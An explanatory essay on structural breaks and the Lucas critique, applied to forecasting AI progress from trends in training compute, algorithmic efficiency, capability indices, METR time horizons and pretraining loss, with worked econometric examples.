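# Structural breaks and the Lucas critique as lessons for forecasting AI progress

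## What is a trend forecast, and what would it mean for a trend to break?

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates a series of measurements. Economists began to take such breaks seriously in the 1970s, when Robert Lucas argued that equations fitted to past data can stop working once a new policy changes how people behave. Statisticians have since developed methods for finding breaks in old data, detecting new ones and forecasting despite them.

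People who forecast AI progress have a version of the same problem. Many of them fit a line to past measurements of computing power, efficiency or test scores and extend it into the future. Human researchers did nearly all the work that produced the earlier progress, but AI systems are doing a growing share of that work.

### The straight line

The simplest trend forecast uses the equation

y = a + b·t + e

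where y is the measurement at time t, a is the starting level, b is the slope (how much y gains per unit of time) and e is noise, meaning whatever pushes a single measurement off the line. The forecaster picks the a and b that make the squared gaps between line and data as small as possible in total, then extends the line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, takes this line as its baseline and compares seven alternatives with it.

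Such a forecast can miss for ordinary reasons, such as too few data points or too much noise. A statistician can estimate these errors from the scatter of the past data, but the estimate is valid only if a and b keep their values after the last data point. The past scatter is not evidence that they will.

Many AI quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each period rather than a constant amount. A quantity that doubles every period, for example, might take the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On an ordinary chart it curves upward more and more steeply, but its base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which form a straight line. In general, if Y = A·e^(bt), then ln Y = ln A + b·t, which is the trend equation with ln A in place of a. The slope b is a growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. A quantity that doubles every seven months has a slope of about 1.19 a year and grows 3.3-fold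 a year.

An error in the slope compounds over time. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four just after the forecast, the quantity grows 64-fold over the next two years instead of the roughly 11-fold the forecaster expected.

### What the AI series measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Outsiders often have to estimate it, either from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. Training compute is an input, and it can grow simply because a company spends more.

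Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gains from a given amount of training compute. If an old recipe needs ten times the compute of a new one to reach the same test score, efficiency has risen tenfold. To measure it, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection typical of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under a doubling every year. Leading laboratories use far more compute than this, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models.

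The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many benchmarks, or standard test sets. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. A combined score is useful because one benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress: early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI spells out the mathematics for a related index, built from mathematics tests and scaled for comparison with the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

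P = σ(s·(θ − d))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With s = 1 and d = 0, a model of ability 0 succeeds half the time, a model of ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time and a model of ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the step from 130 to 140 is the same real gain as the step from 140 to 150, which matters when a forecaster cares whether the line is straight.

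METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure with more familiar units in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It runs the AI agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve of the form

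P(success) = σ(β·(ln H − ln m))

where m is the task's length in human minutes and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At m = H the curve passes through 50%, so H is the time horizon.

David Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples of the tasks in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking which of a few files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes a machine-learning engineer roughly eight hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

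The measurements are weakest for long tasks, and METR warned that those above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite in use for most of 2026. In November, METR published further measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

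Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one fresh from its first stage of training on text, predicts text it has not seen, so it involves no tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, so lower scores are better. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average score over all the words of a test text (strictly, over tokens, the short chunks into which software cuts the text).

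In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the record as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code.

These series can diverge. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but barely changed loss.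 A forecaster who refers to "the trend in AI" therefore has to specify which series they mean.

### Ways a trend can change

Suppose a series starts at 10 and gains 2 each period. The table shows that series undisturbed and then with four kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Periods 1 to 8 | Gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | always 2 |
| Level shift | 10, 12, 14, 16, 23, 25, 27, 29 | 2, apart from a single gain of 7 |
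| Slope change | 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32 | 2, then 4 for good |
| Gradual drift | 10, 12, 14.3, 16.9, 19.8, 23, 26.5, 30.3 | 2, 2.3, 2.6 and so on |
| Switch between regimes | 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 26, 28, 30 | 2, then 4 for three periods, then 2 again |

A level shift is a one-time jump, and a slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth. One equation covers both:

y = a + b·t + δ·D + γ·(t − T)·D + e

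Here T is the last period before the break, and D is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards. The level shift in the table has δ = 5 and γ = 0, and the slope change has δ = 0 and γ = 2. A break can include both. In Epoch AI's best description of several AI measures since 2023, a jump and a steeper slope arrived with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer.

Gradual drift changes a trend without a single break date. A forecaster can model it by adding a term c·t² to the trend line, or by using a more dramatic curve such as a + b/(t₀ − t), which approaches infinity as t approaches the finite date t₀. In a switch between regimes, the process moves back and forth between a few states, as economies do between booms and recessions. Strictly speaking, a spell in one state is not a lasting change if it later ends, but nobody can tell during the spell that it will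 end.

The distinctions matter more the further ahead one looks. Extending the table to period 12 puts the level shift at 37, the slope change at 48 and the drift at 48.5. Anyone choosing between the last two from noisy data at that point would be guessing. By period 20, the slope change is at 80 and the drift is at about 99.

OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster early in 2026, and people dispute whether this is a slope change or a level shift. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall is closer to a level shift spread over several models, and it should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas a true slope change would persist.

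A series can also bend because of how analysts assemble it. Charts of the AI frontier usually include only models that beat every earlier model from any laboratory. If one laboratory speeds up and takes the lead, its slope becomes the frontier's slope, even if no other laboratory has changed pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing comment thread, nostalgebraist (2024) attributes the 2024 bend in the ECI to this effect, saying that OpenAI sped up.

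### When the ruler changes

So far y has stood for the quantity itself, but in practice it is a measurement, and measurement methods change. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 existing models again (METR, 2026). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. With older models moving down and newer ones up, the trend line steepened, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The old and new trends were fitted to overlapping but not identical sets of models, but most of the change came from the new tasks, and progress in the models themselves had not sped up. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

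Analysis choices can have the same effect without any new tasks. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a curve-fitting mistake. The fix changed the slope because it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the ability of successive models grew at a steady pace, their time horizons would rise quickly through that range and then appear to slow down.

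Loss has a similar problem, because it is an average per token and depends on how software splits the text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 100. The loss is 1.0 if the passage is split into 100 tokens and 1.25 if it is split into 80 longer ones, even though the passage as a whole is predicted equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's record may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected move to longer tokens would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact but does not rule it out.

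### Patterns and mechanisms

Every forecast so far has relied on a reduced-form relationship, a pattern fitted to observed data without modelling what produces it. A structural model instead uses equations that describe the mechanism and are meant to hold when its inputs change.

A toy example shows how a trend forecast differs from a structural one. Suppose y grows by k·R each period, where R is the number of researchers and k is how much each one contributes. With 100 researchers and k = 0.02, y grows by 2 per period, and a forecaster who ignores researchers can fit the data with a line of slope b = 2. If AI assistants then double the researchers' effective labour (a researcher uplift of 2), y grows by 4 per period and the line fails. The structural model still works if R is counted as 200 effective researchers and k hasn't changed. Economists would call k a policy-invariant parameter,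 meaning that it keeps its value when a policy or another part of the system changes.

That proviso matters a lot, because k falls as effective labour rises if ideas get harder to find or researchers have to wait for scarce computers. A structural model with the wrong constants may forecast no better than the trend line.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, similarly contrasts extrapolating from past capabilities with reasoning from factors such as the brain's computing power and the available training data. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for forecasting progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but the less reliable one for tasks it cannot yet do at all. One of Erdil's examples of a failed extrapolation is a 2013 study that treated automation as dependent on whether a programmer could write explicit rules for each job.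 Within a decade, deep learning, in which a network learns its own rules from data, had removed that dependence.

Reasoning from mechanism also relies on uncertain assumptions. Erdil assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between 10^30 and 10^45 FLOP of search, with every power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase in cumulative computation by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen powers, which gives about a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. Erdil halves this to allow for error in the model. Different endpoints would change the estimate, and the thousandfold increase is itself an extrapolated trend. Most forecasts combine reasoning from mechanism with trend extrapolation.

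Automation of AI research means AI systems doing AI development work that human researchers and engineers used to do. The central question here is whether past trends stay informative once AI does much of that work. A forecaster with only a fitted line needs to know whether its slope, b, depends on who does the research.

Anthropic has written a version of this question into its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration in two parts. Progress must run, or look set to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet"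 it. A trend line can provide evidence about whether the rate has doubled but cannot establish the cause, since a bigger computing budget could bend the line just as far.

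## What did Lucas argue about relationships estimated from past data?

In the early 1970s, governments and central banks compared economic policies using large systems of equations fitted to past data. To estimate the effect of a tax cut, an official put the cut into the equations and simulated the next few years. The equations had forecast well, and people took that as a reason to trust the simulations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that accurate past forecasts were no reason to trust the simulations, because the tax cut might change the coefficients in the equations, and those forecasts came from before the change.

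Fève's (2014) lecture notes, *The Lucas Critique*, illustrate the point with the Banque de France in Paris, which nobody has ever robbed. That record does not justify dismissing the guards, because they deter criminals.

### The formal statement

The method under attack describes the whole economy with an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy (such as output, prices and employment), x is whatever governments and outside events impose on it, such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. θ is the list of fitted coefficients, whereas in the benchmark formula it stood for model ability. Economists estimate θ from past data and then simulate the economy under different future paths of x. Comparing the results is only meaningful if θ is the same on every path.

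Lucas saw no reason to expect the coefficients, θ, to stay the same when policy changes. They summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and firms invest, that depend on what people expect about future income, prices and taxes. A policy that changes how income or taxes behave gives people a reason to decide differently. Holding θ fixed means assuming that people keep their old expectations under the new policy.

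The paper therefore replaces the single equation with two:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first equation is the policy rule. Its parameters, λ, might include how strongly a central bank raises interest rates when prices rise, and η covers random departures from the rule. A change of policy is a change in λ, which alters both the path of x and θ. The old simulations allowed for the change in x but held θ fixed. A relationship fitted under the old λ then has a structural break at the date of the change.

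### One case in numbers

For household spending, θ(λ) can be written out in full. In Whelan (2021), *Rational Expectations and Consumption*, households want steady spending and can save or borrow at interest rate r. Each year they spend a fraction r/(1+r) of the sum of their assets and the present value of all the income they expect to earn.

Suppose income rises by one dollar, and households expect a share ρ of the rise to survive each year, so that ρ is left after one year, ρ² after two, and so on. The present value of the rise is

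1 + ρ/(1+r) + (ρ/(1+r))² + … = (1+r)/(1+r−ρ)

and multiplying by r/(1+r) gives the extra spending this year:

r/(1+r−ρ)

With an interest rate of 5%, the results are as follows.

| Share of the rise that survives each year (ρ) | Extra spending per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| 0 (a one-off payment) | $0.05 |
| 0.5 | $0.09 |
| 0.9 | $0.33 |
| 1 (a permanent rise) | $1.00 |

An economist who collects data while ρ is 0.9 will find that households spend 33 cents of each extra dollar. The finding could hold for decades. If a new tax policy then makes income changes shorter-lived, so that ρ drops to 0.5, the fitted equation still predicts $333 of spending from a $1,000 rise in income, but households that understand the policy spend $91. Neither their preferences nor the interest rate has changed. In the notation above, ρ is part of λ, the coefficient of 0.33 is part of θ, and the formula r/(1+r−ρ)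 is θ(λ).

The gap is larger in Whelan's own example, where households are used to income that grows by 2% a year and the interest rate is 6%. A regression on their past behaviour implies $1.50 of extra spending per dollar of tax cut, because in the past a higher income also meant higher income in every later year. A tax cut that lasts one year would actually raise spending by less than 6 cents per dollar.

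Real households plan ahead less than this. Whelan reports that John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw estimated in 1990 that about half of consumers simply spend their current income. If those consumers receive half of the extra dollars, the coefficient in the first example drops from 0.67 to 0.55 instead of from 0.33 to 0.09. The size of the break therefore depends on how many people look ahead. Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice.

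The economist could not have discovered this problem by collecting more data under the old policy. While ρ stays at 0.9, "households spend 33 cents of each extra dollar" and "households spend r/(1+r) of any change in their expected lifetime resources" fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only once ρ changes. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), Thomas Sargent made this point most sharply in 1976, using two equations that had identical errors under the existing policy and differed only in which would still hold under a new one.

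A more flexible statistical method has the same limitation. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) describes an airline that uses machine learning to estimate how customers respond to the price of business-class seats. The airline then makes free upgrades harder to get for commuters who take many cheap flights. Fernández-Villaverde, who takes a few expensive flights a year, now has a better chance of a free upgrade, so he refuses to pay prices he would have accepted before. The airline can't estimate the size of this effect from sales data collected before the change. It could experiment with its upgrade rules, but only occasionally if it wants to keep its customers.

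### The tax credit and the Phillips curve

Lucas's second case was an investment tax credit, a discount that the government gives firms on new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But governments used the credit to stimulate investment in slumps, so it was meant to be temporary. Firms that know this buy heavily while the discount lasts and hold back while they wait for it to return. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, a frequent, short-lived credit changes the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and slower adjustment would probably reduce them somewhat.

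In the spending example, people respond less to a change they expect to be temporary, but here they respond more. So a forecaster can know that a coefficient will shift without knowing in which direction.

The third case was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, producers see the price of their own product go up but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They hedge by producing a little more. In simplified form,

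output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then puts output 1% above trend, and an economist with data from this period finds a dependable trade-off. If the government tries to exploit it by running 4% inflation permanently, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

The slope, s, can change too. It is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general price level and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. If τ² and σ² are equal, the fraction is one half. If erratic policy then triples σ², the fraction falls to one quarter, because producers now attribute most price rises to inflation. The same surprise in inflation then produces half as much extra output.

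### Versions that need no expectations

People's expectations drive all three of these cases, but the underlying idea is older and more general. Lucas acknowledged that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of the criticism. One of them, Trygve Haavelmo, gave the example of a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944). Speed tests on a flat, dry road could establish a precise relationship between pressure on the throttle and top speed. A driver can rely on that relationship, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said such a relationship has very little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more because they hold whatever happens to the rest of the car.

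Formally, a relationship is more autonomous if it holds in a larger portion of the structures that an economy might plausibly have. Haavelmo took the term from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

For an example closer to policy, suppose banks raise interest rates whenever firms borrow more than households save, and such borrowing also pushes up prices. Interest rates and prices then rise together, and someone with only the data might conclude that high rates cause high prices. In Haavelmo's model, however, higher rates discourage borrowing and hold prices down. The pattern depends on how banks set rates, so it breaks if they start setting them differently, even though households and firms respond to rates exactly as before.

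This kind of failure is more relevant to a trend in technology, where the concern is that the process producing the progress will change. The 2019 paper *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* likewise lists technological breakthroughs and financial crises, along with responses to policy, among the causes of unstable coefficients.

Haavelmo also argued that such breaks surprise researchers because data from a limited period often look simpler than theory suggests they should. Some of the factors that matter happen not to vary during that period, so researchers drop them from their equations and later cannot explain the break.

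Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group based in Chicago from 1939 to 1955, tried to build models from relationships that would survive a change of policy. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the group with the notions of structural and policy-invariant parameters. Textbook candidates for such parameters, according to *Dynamic Programming* (2024), include people's preferences, the rate at which they discount the future, and production technologies. Lucas noted, however, that technological change shifts production relationships even when policy and expectations stay the same.

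Leonid Hurwicz built this limitation into the definition of a structural relationship in 1962. As Heckman (2023) presents it in *Econometric Causality*, a relationship is structural if it stays the same under a particular class of interventions, not necessarily under all of them. The type of equation and the method of estimation don't determine whether it is structural. Calling a model structural therefore makes little sense without naming the changes under which it is supposed to hold.

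Jacob Marschak had pointed out in 1953 that a forecaster may not need to know the whole structure. For many questions, it is enough to know some combination of parameters, provided the policy leaves that combination unchanged. Heckman (2010) calls this Marschak's Maxim in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. In the earlier toy model, y grows by k·R each period, where R is the effective number of researchers and k is the contribution of each. If R doubles while k halves, their product is unchanged, so the trend line stays accurate.

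### Goodhart's law

People often confuse the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its more popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law applies when someone puts pressure on the regularity, but the Lucas critique can apply without that pressure. In the spending example, the 33-cent coefficient changed because income had become less persistent, even though nobody was trying to influence the coefficient. Both apply to the Phillips curve, because the government was deliberately exploiting the fitted relationship.

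The distinction also matters for AI benchmarks. If developers train models on questions that closely resemble a popular test, scores can rise faster than ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can change the measured trend even when the research process stays the same.

### What the critique leaves standing

Trend forecasts can still be useful even if the critique is right. Lucas praised the short-term record of the large econometric models and wrote that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Haavelmo similarly distinguished a relationship's autonomy from how long it lasts, which depends on the changes that happen to occur. The throttle test, for example, predicts a car's speed well until something in the car changes.

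A forecast can fail for the same reason as a policy simulation if the policy rule changes before the forecast date, so Fève oversimplifies in telling students that the critique applies only to policy evaluation. Lucas warned of large, unpredictable errors in longer-term forecasts. He also gave an example of a short-term failure, in which people change their spending habits immediately when the government announces a tax surcharge as temporary.

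Forecasters in the 1970s already acted as if their coefficients drifted. They largely ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often and adjusted them whenever recent predictions had all missed in the same direction. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recommended a forecasting method in which the coefficients, θ, take a small random step every period, and Lucas used it as an idealised description of what forecasters were already doing. Forecasts made this way can be accurate in the short run and nearly useless in the long run. If the slope of a trend takes a random step each year with a typical size of 0.1, this drift typically causes an error of 0.1 after one year and about 2, twenty times as large, after ten.

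The critique also doesn't rule out predicting the effects of a new policy. An economist who knows θ(λ) can calculate the new coefficients, just as the spending formula gave a new coefficient when ρ fell to 0.5. Lucas thought this was feasible for policy rules that people understand and that the government announces in advance, but not for arbitrary, unannounced decisions. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (a 2020 critique of that literature) argues that Lucas's paper exaggerated the difficulty. The 2020 paper treats it as a problem of separating the policy rule's parameters from those of the rest of the economy.

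When a policy has no precedent, past data contain no example of how people behave under it. Lucas thought this made the American investment tax credit of 1962 difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess accurately, because nobody could tell what rule firms believed the government was following.

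## How well has the Lucas critique held up when tested?

The Lucas critique owes much of its reputation to the visible failure of the Phillips curve in the 1970s. The table shows annual averages for US consumer price inflation and unemployment.

| Year | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 1965 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1969 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 1971 | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 1975 | 9.1% | 8.5% |
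| 1980 | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| 1983 | 3.2% | 9.6% |

Through the 1960s, inflation rose and unemployment fell. Extending that pattern to 1975, when inflation was 9.1%, would have meant predicting unemployment below 3.5%, but it was 8.5%. In 1978, Lucas and Thomas Sargent pointed out that, according to Keynesian models of the time, the inflationary policies of the 1970s should have produced the lowest unemployment of any decade since the 1940s, but unemployment was the highest since the 1930s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale", as quoted in Sergi's history of the debate, *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*.

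A successful prediction also supported the critics. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who likewise based their argument on expectations, correctly predicted that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last.

The episode is a messy test of Lucas's mechanism, though, because oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and a shock like that raises prices and unemployment whatever people expect. Economists also repaired the curve by adding a term for expected inflation, which they usually approximated with recent inflation. Lucas distrusted that kind of equation too, because people who understand a new policy won't simply expect past inflation to continue.

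Olivier Blanchard tested one of these backward-looking curves in 1984. Paul Volcker had become chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and tightened policy sharply. According to Sergi, Blanchard fitted two standard relationships to data from before the change, then refitted them with the later years added to see whether the coefficients moved. They moved in the equation linking short-term and long-term interest rates, but not in the Phillips curve.

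### Super-exogeneity

Blanchard's mixed result fits something Lucas and Sargent had themselves conceded, that whether a model is structural "is an empirical, not a theoretical" question. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard gave economists a formal way to ask it in 1983. In a simplified version, a policy variable x and people's behaviour y follow

x(t) = λ·x(t−1) + η(t)

y(t) = θ·x(t) + ε(t)

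Here λ describes how policy behaves and θ describes how people respond to it. The variable x is super-exogenous for θ if an economist can estimate θ from the second equation alone without losing information, and if θ stays the same when λ changes. If Lucas is right about a relationship, x is not super-exogenous in it.

To test for it, an economist first looks for dates when the equation for x broke, then checks whether the equation for y broke at the same dates. One way to check is to add terms to the equation for y that switch on at each date and see whether they improve the fit. In the earlier spending example, the income and spending equations should break at the same time if the critique holds. A break in the income equation alone would count against it.

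Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and classified the evidence in each. They found almost no empirical support for the critique. In their example, the British demand for money, super-exogeneity tests gave evidence against the critique, and they reported similar results from numerous studies of other relationships.

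These results count against the critique only if the tests would have detected a break when there was one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with an artificial economy in which people look ahead, so the critique applies by construction. The model's central bank switched between money-supply rules estimated for the terms of three Federal Reserve chairmen, and the switches changed the economy's behaviour by a statistically significant amount. Lindé then ran the super-exogeneity test on simulated data for consumption and money demand. In samples as short as those economists have, the test far too often failed to detect the change.

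### Why the breaks were hard to see

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's model fit the economy's movements poorly and that few people still used such simple consumption and money-demand equations. Rudebusch instead asked why backward-looking models of output and inflation often seemed stable even though several studies had found clear breaks in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates over the same years.

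The studies described the Federal Reserve's behaviour with a Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor:

interest rate = g × inflation + h × output gap

where the output gap is how far output stands above its sustainable level. (The constant term is left out.) Taylor estimated g at 0.81 for 1960 to 1979 and 1.53 for 1987 to 1997, while h rose from 0.25 to 0.77. The central bank's response to a point of extra inflation had nearly doubled.

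Rudebusch simulated 30 years of quarterly data under an early rule and 30 more under a later one, in economies where people know the current rule and plan accordingly. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the data and ran a Chow test, which compares one set of coefficients for the whole period with separate sets for each half. Every simulation contained a real break, and he ran the test at the true break date, which made the break easier to detect. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of three pairs of rules and three forward-looking economies, testing the output and inflation equations separately.

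With no break, the test would falsely signal a break in about 5% of samples. With the break, the median detection rate across the 18 cases was 6%, and the highest was 15.8%. A finding of "no break" is therefore very weak evidence that a relationship held. Even at the 15.8% detection rate, someone who initially thought it equally likely that the relationship broke or held should become only 53% confident that it held after a negative result.

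Rudebusch did not blame the test, which has detected breaks in plenty of other equations. The coefficients themselves had moved very little. For a small policy change, the shift in a coefficient is approximately

Δθ ≈ (dθ/dλ) · Δλ

so it can be small because the policy change was small or because θ is insensitive to it. The spending formula from the previous section, with interest at 5%, shows how much the sensitivity can vary. If the persistence of income rises from 0.50 to 0.55, spending out of an extra dollar goes from 9 cents to 10. An equally large rise from 0.90 to 0.95 takes it from 33 cents to 50.

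In Rudebusch's economies, the sensitivity depended heavily on how strongly output reacts to interest rates. When he raised that reaction from 0.09 to 0.2, a fairly extreme value, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%. Making people more forward-looking did not always have the same effect, because the most forward-looking economy returned to normal so quickly after a shock that the policy rule made little difference.

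A seemingly small shift in coefficients can matter over long horizons. In one of the simulated economies, the change of rule cut the combined coefficient on past inflation from 0.90 to 0.73. If nothing else in that equation responded, a permanent one-point push would eventually raise inflation by 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 points with the first coefficient and by 1/(1 − 0.73) = 3.7 points with the second. Output and interest rates do respond in the complete model, and there Rudebusch found that inflation and output followed quite similar paths whichever rule had generated the data.

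Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They simulated a 1970s policy that responded much more weakly to inflation. If the central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation rises, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, and expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling. Switching to a firmer rule changes the coefficients in the fitted equations, but it also stabilizes the economy, which makes the equations' random errors smaller. The standard Chow test assumes that the errors are equally large before and after the break. After correcting for the change in error size, Lubik and Surico found breaks in both the simulated data and actual US data.

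Rudebusch had deliberately excluded such weak policies. His method requires an economy that settles down under each rule, so he raised Taylor's early estimate of 0.81 to 1.1 and the later one in proportion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how unusual the policy of the 1970s was. Rudebusch also warned that a model that had remained accurate through past policy changes would not necessarily remain accurate through a change outside historical experience.

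Eric Leeper and Tao Zha had suggested a way to judge in advance whether a policy change is too "modest" to alter people's behaviour detectably, and Lubik and Surico borrow their term. They compare a planned action with the central bank's ordinary surprises. Suppose its interest-rate surprises typically measure 0.25 points a quarter and are independent of one another, so that over four quarters they typically add up to 0.5 points. A plan that adds 0.4 points over the same period is within the usual range, and people have no reason to suspect a new rule. A plan that adds 2 points is four times the typical total, and an economist should hesitate to use coefficients from the old data. Leeper and Zha judged that many actions central bankers routinely discuss are modest in this sense, though still large enough to change the forecast in ways that matter.

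Christopher Sims doubted that permanent changes in policy rules were the right thing to study. If people already think that policy may switch between a tough rule and a lenient one, they allow for both, and they learn less from an actual switch than Lucas assumed.

The size of the change matters just as much in the toy model of AI progress. AI assistants that raise researchers' effective labour by only 5% steepen the slope from 2 to 2.1, which a forecaster would hardly notice in noisy data. If a trend line has held through a few gains of that size, that is little evidence that it would hold if AI doubled effective labour.

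### Do structural parameters stay constant?

Many economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the movements of the whole economy from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms. They hoped the parameters of these models would stay the same when policy changed.

At first, this was largely an assumption. Sergi recounts how Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published an influential model in 1982 that contained no government policy. They checked that it reproduced the ups and downs of American data and wrote that its parameters would not change with policy because they described preferences and technology. Beth Ingram and Eric Leeper replied in 1990 that if policy has no effect on private decisions, there is nothing to evaluate. If it does have an effect, parameters taken from a model without policy already contain the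 effects of whatever policy was in force, and should change when that policy does.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) later tested the parameters directly in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* They estimated a DSGE model on American data, allowing its parameters to drift and the people in the model to take the drift into account. They found strong evidence that both the central bank's rule and the parameters governing how firms and households set prices and wages had changed.

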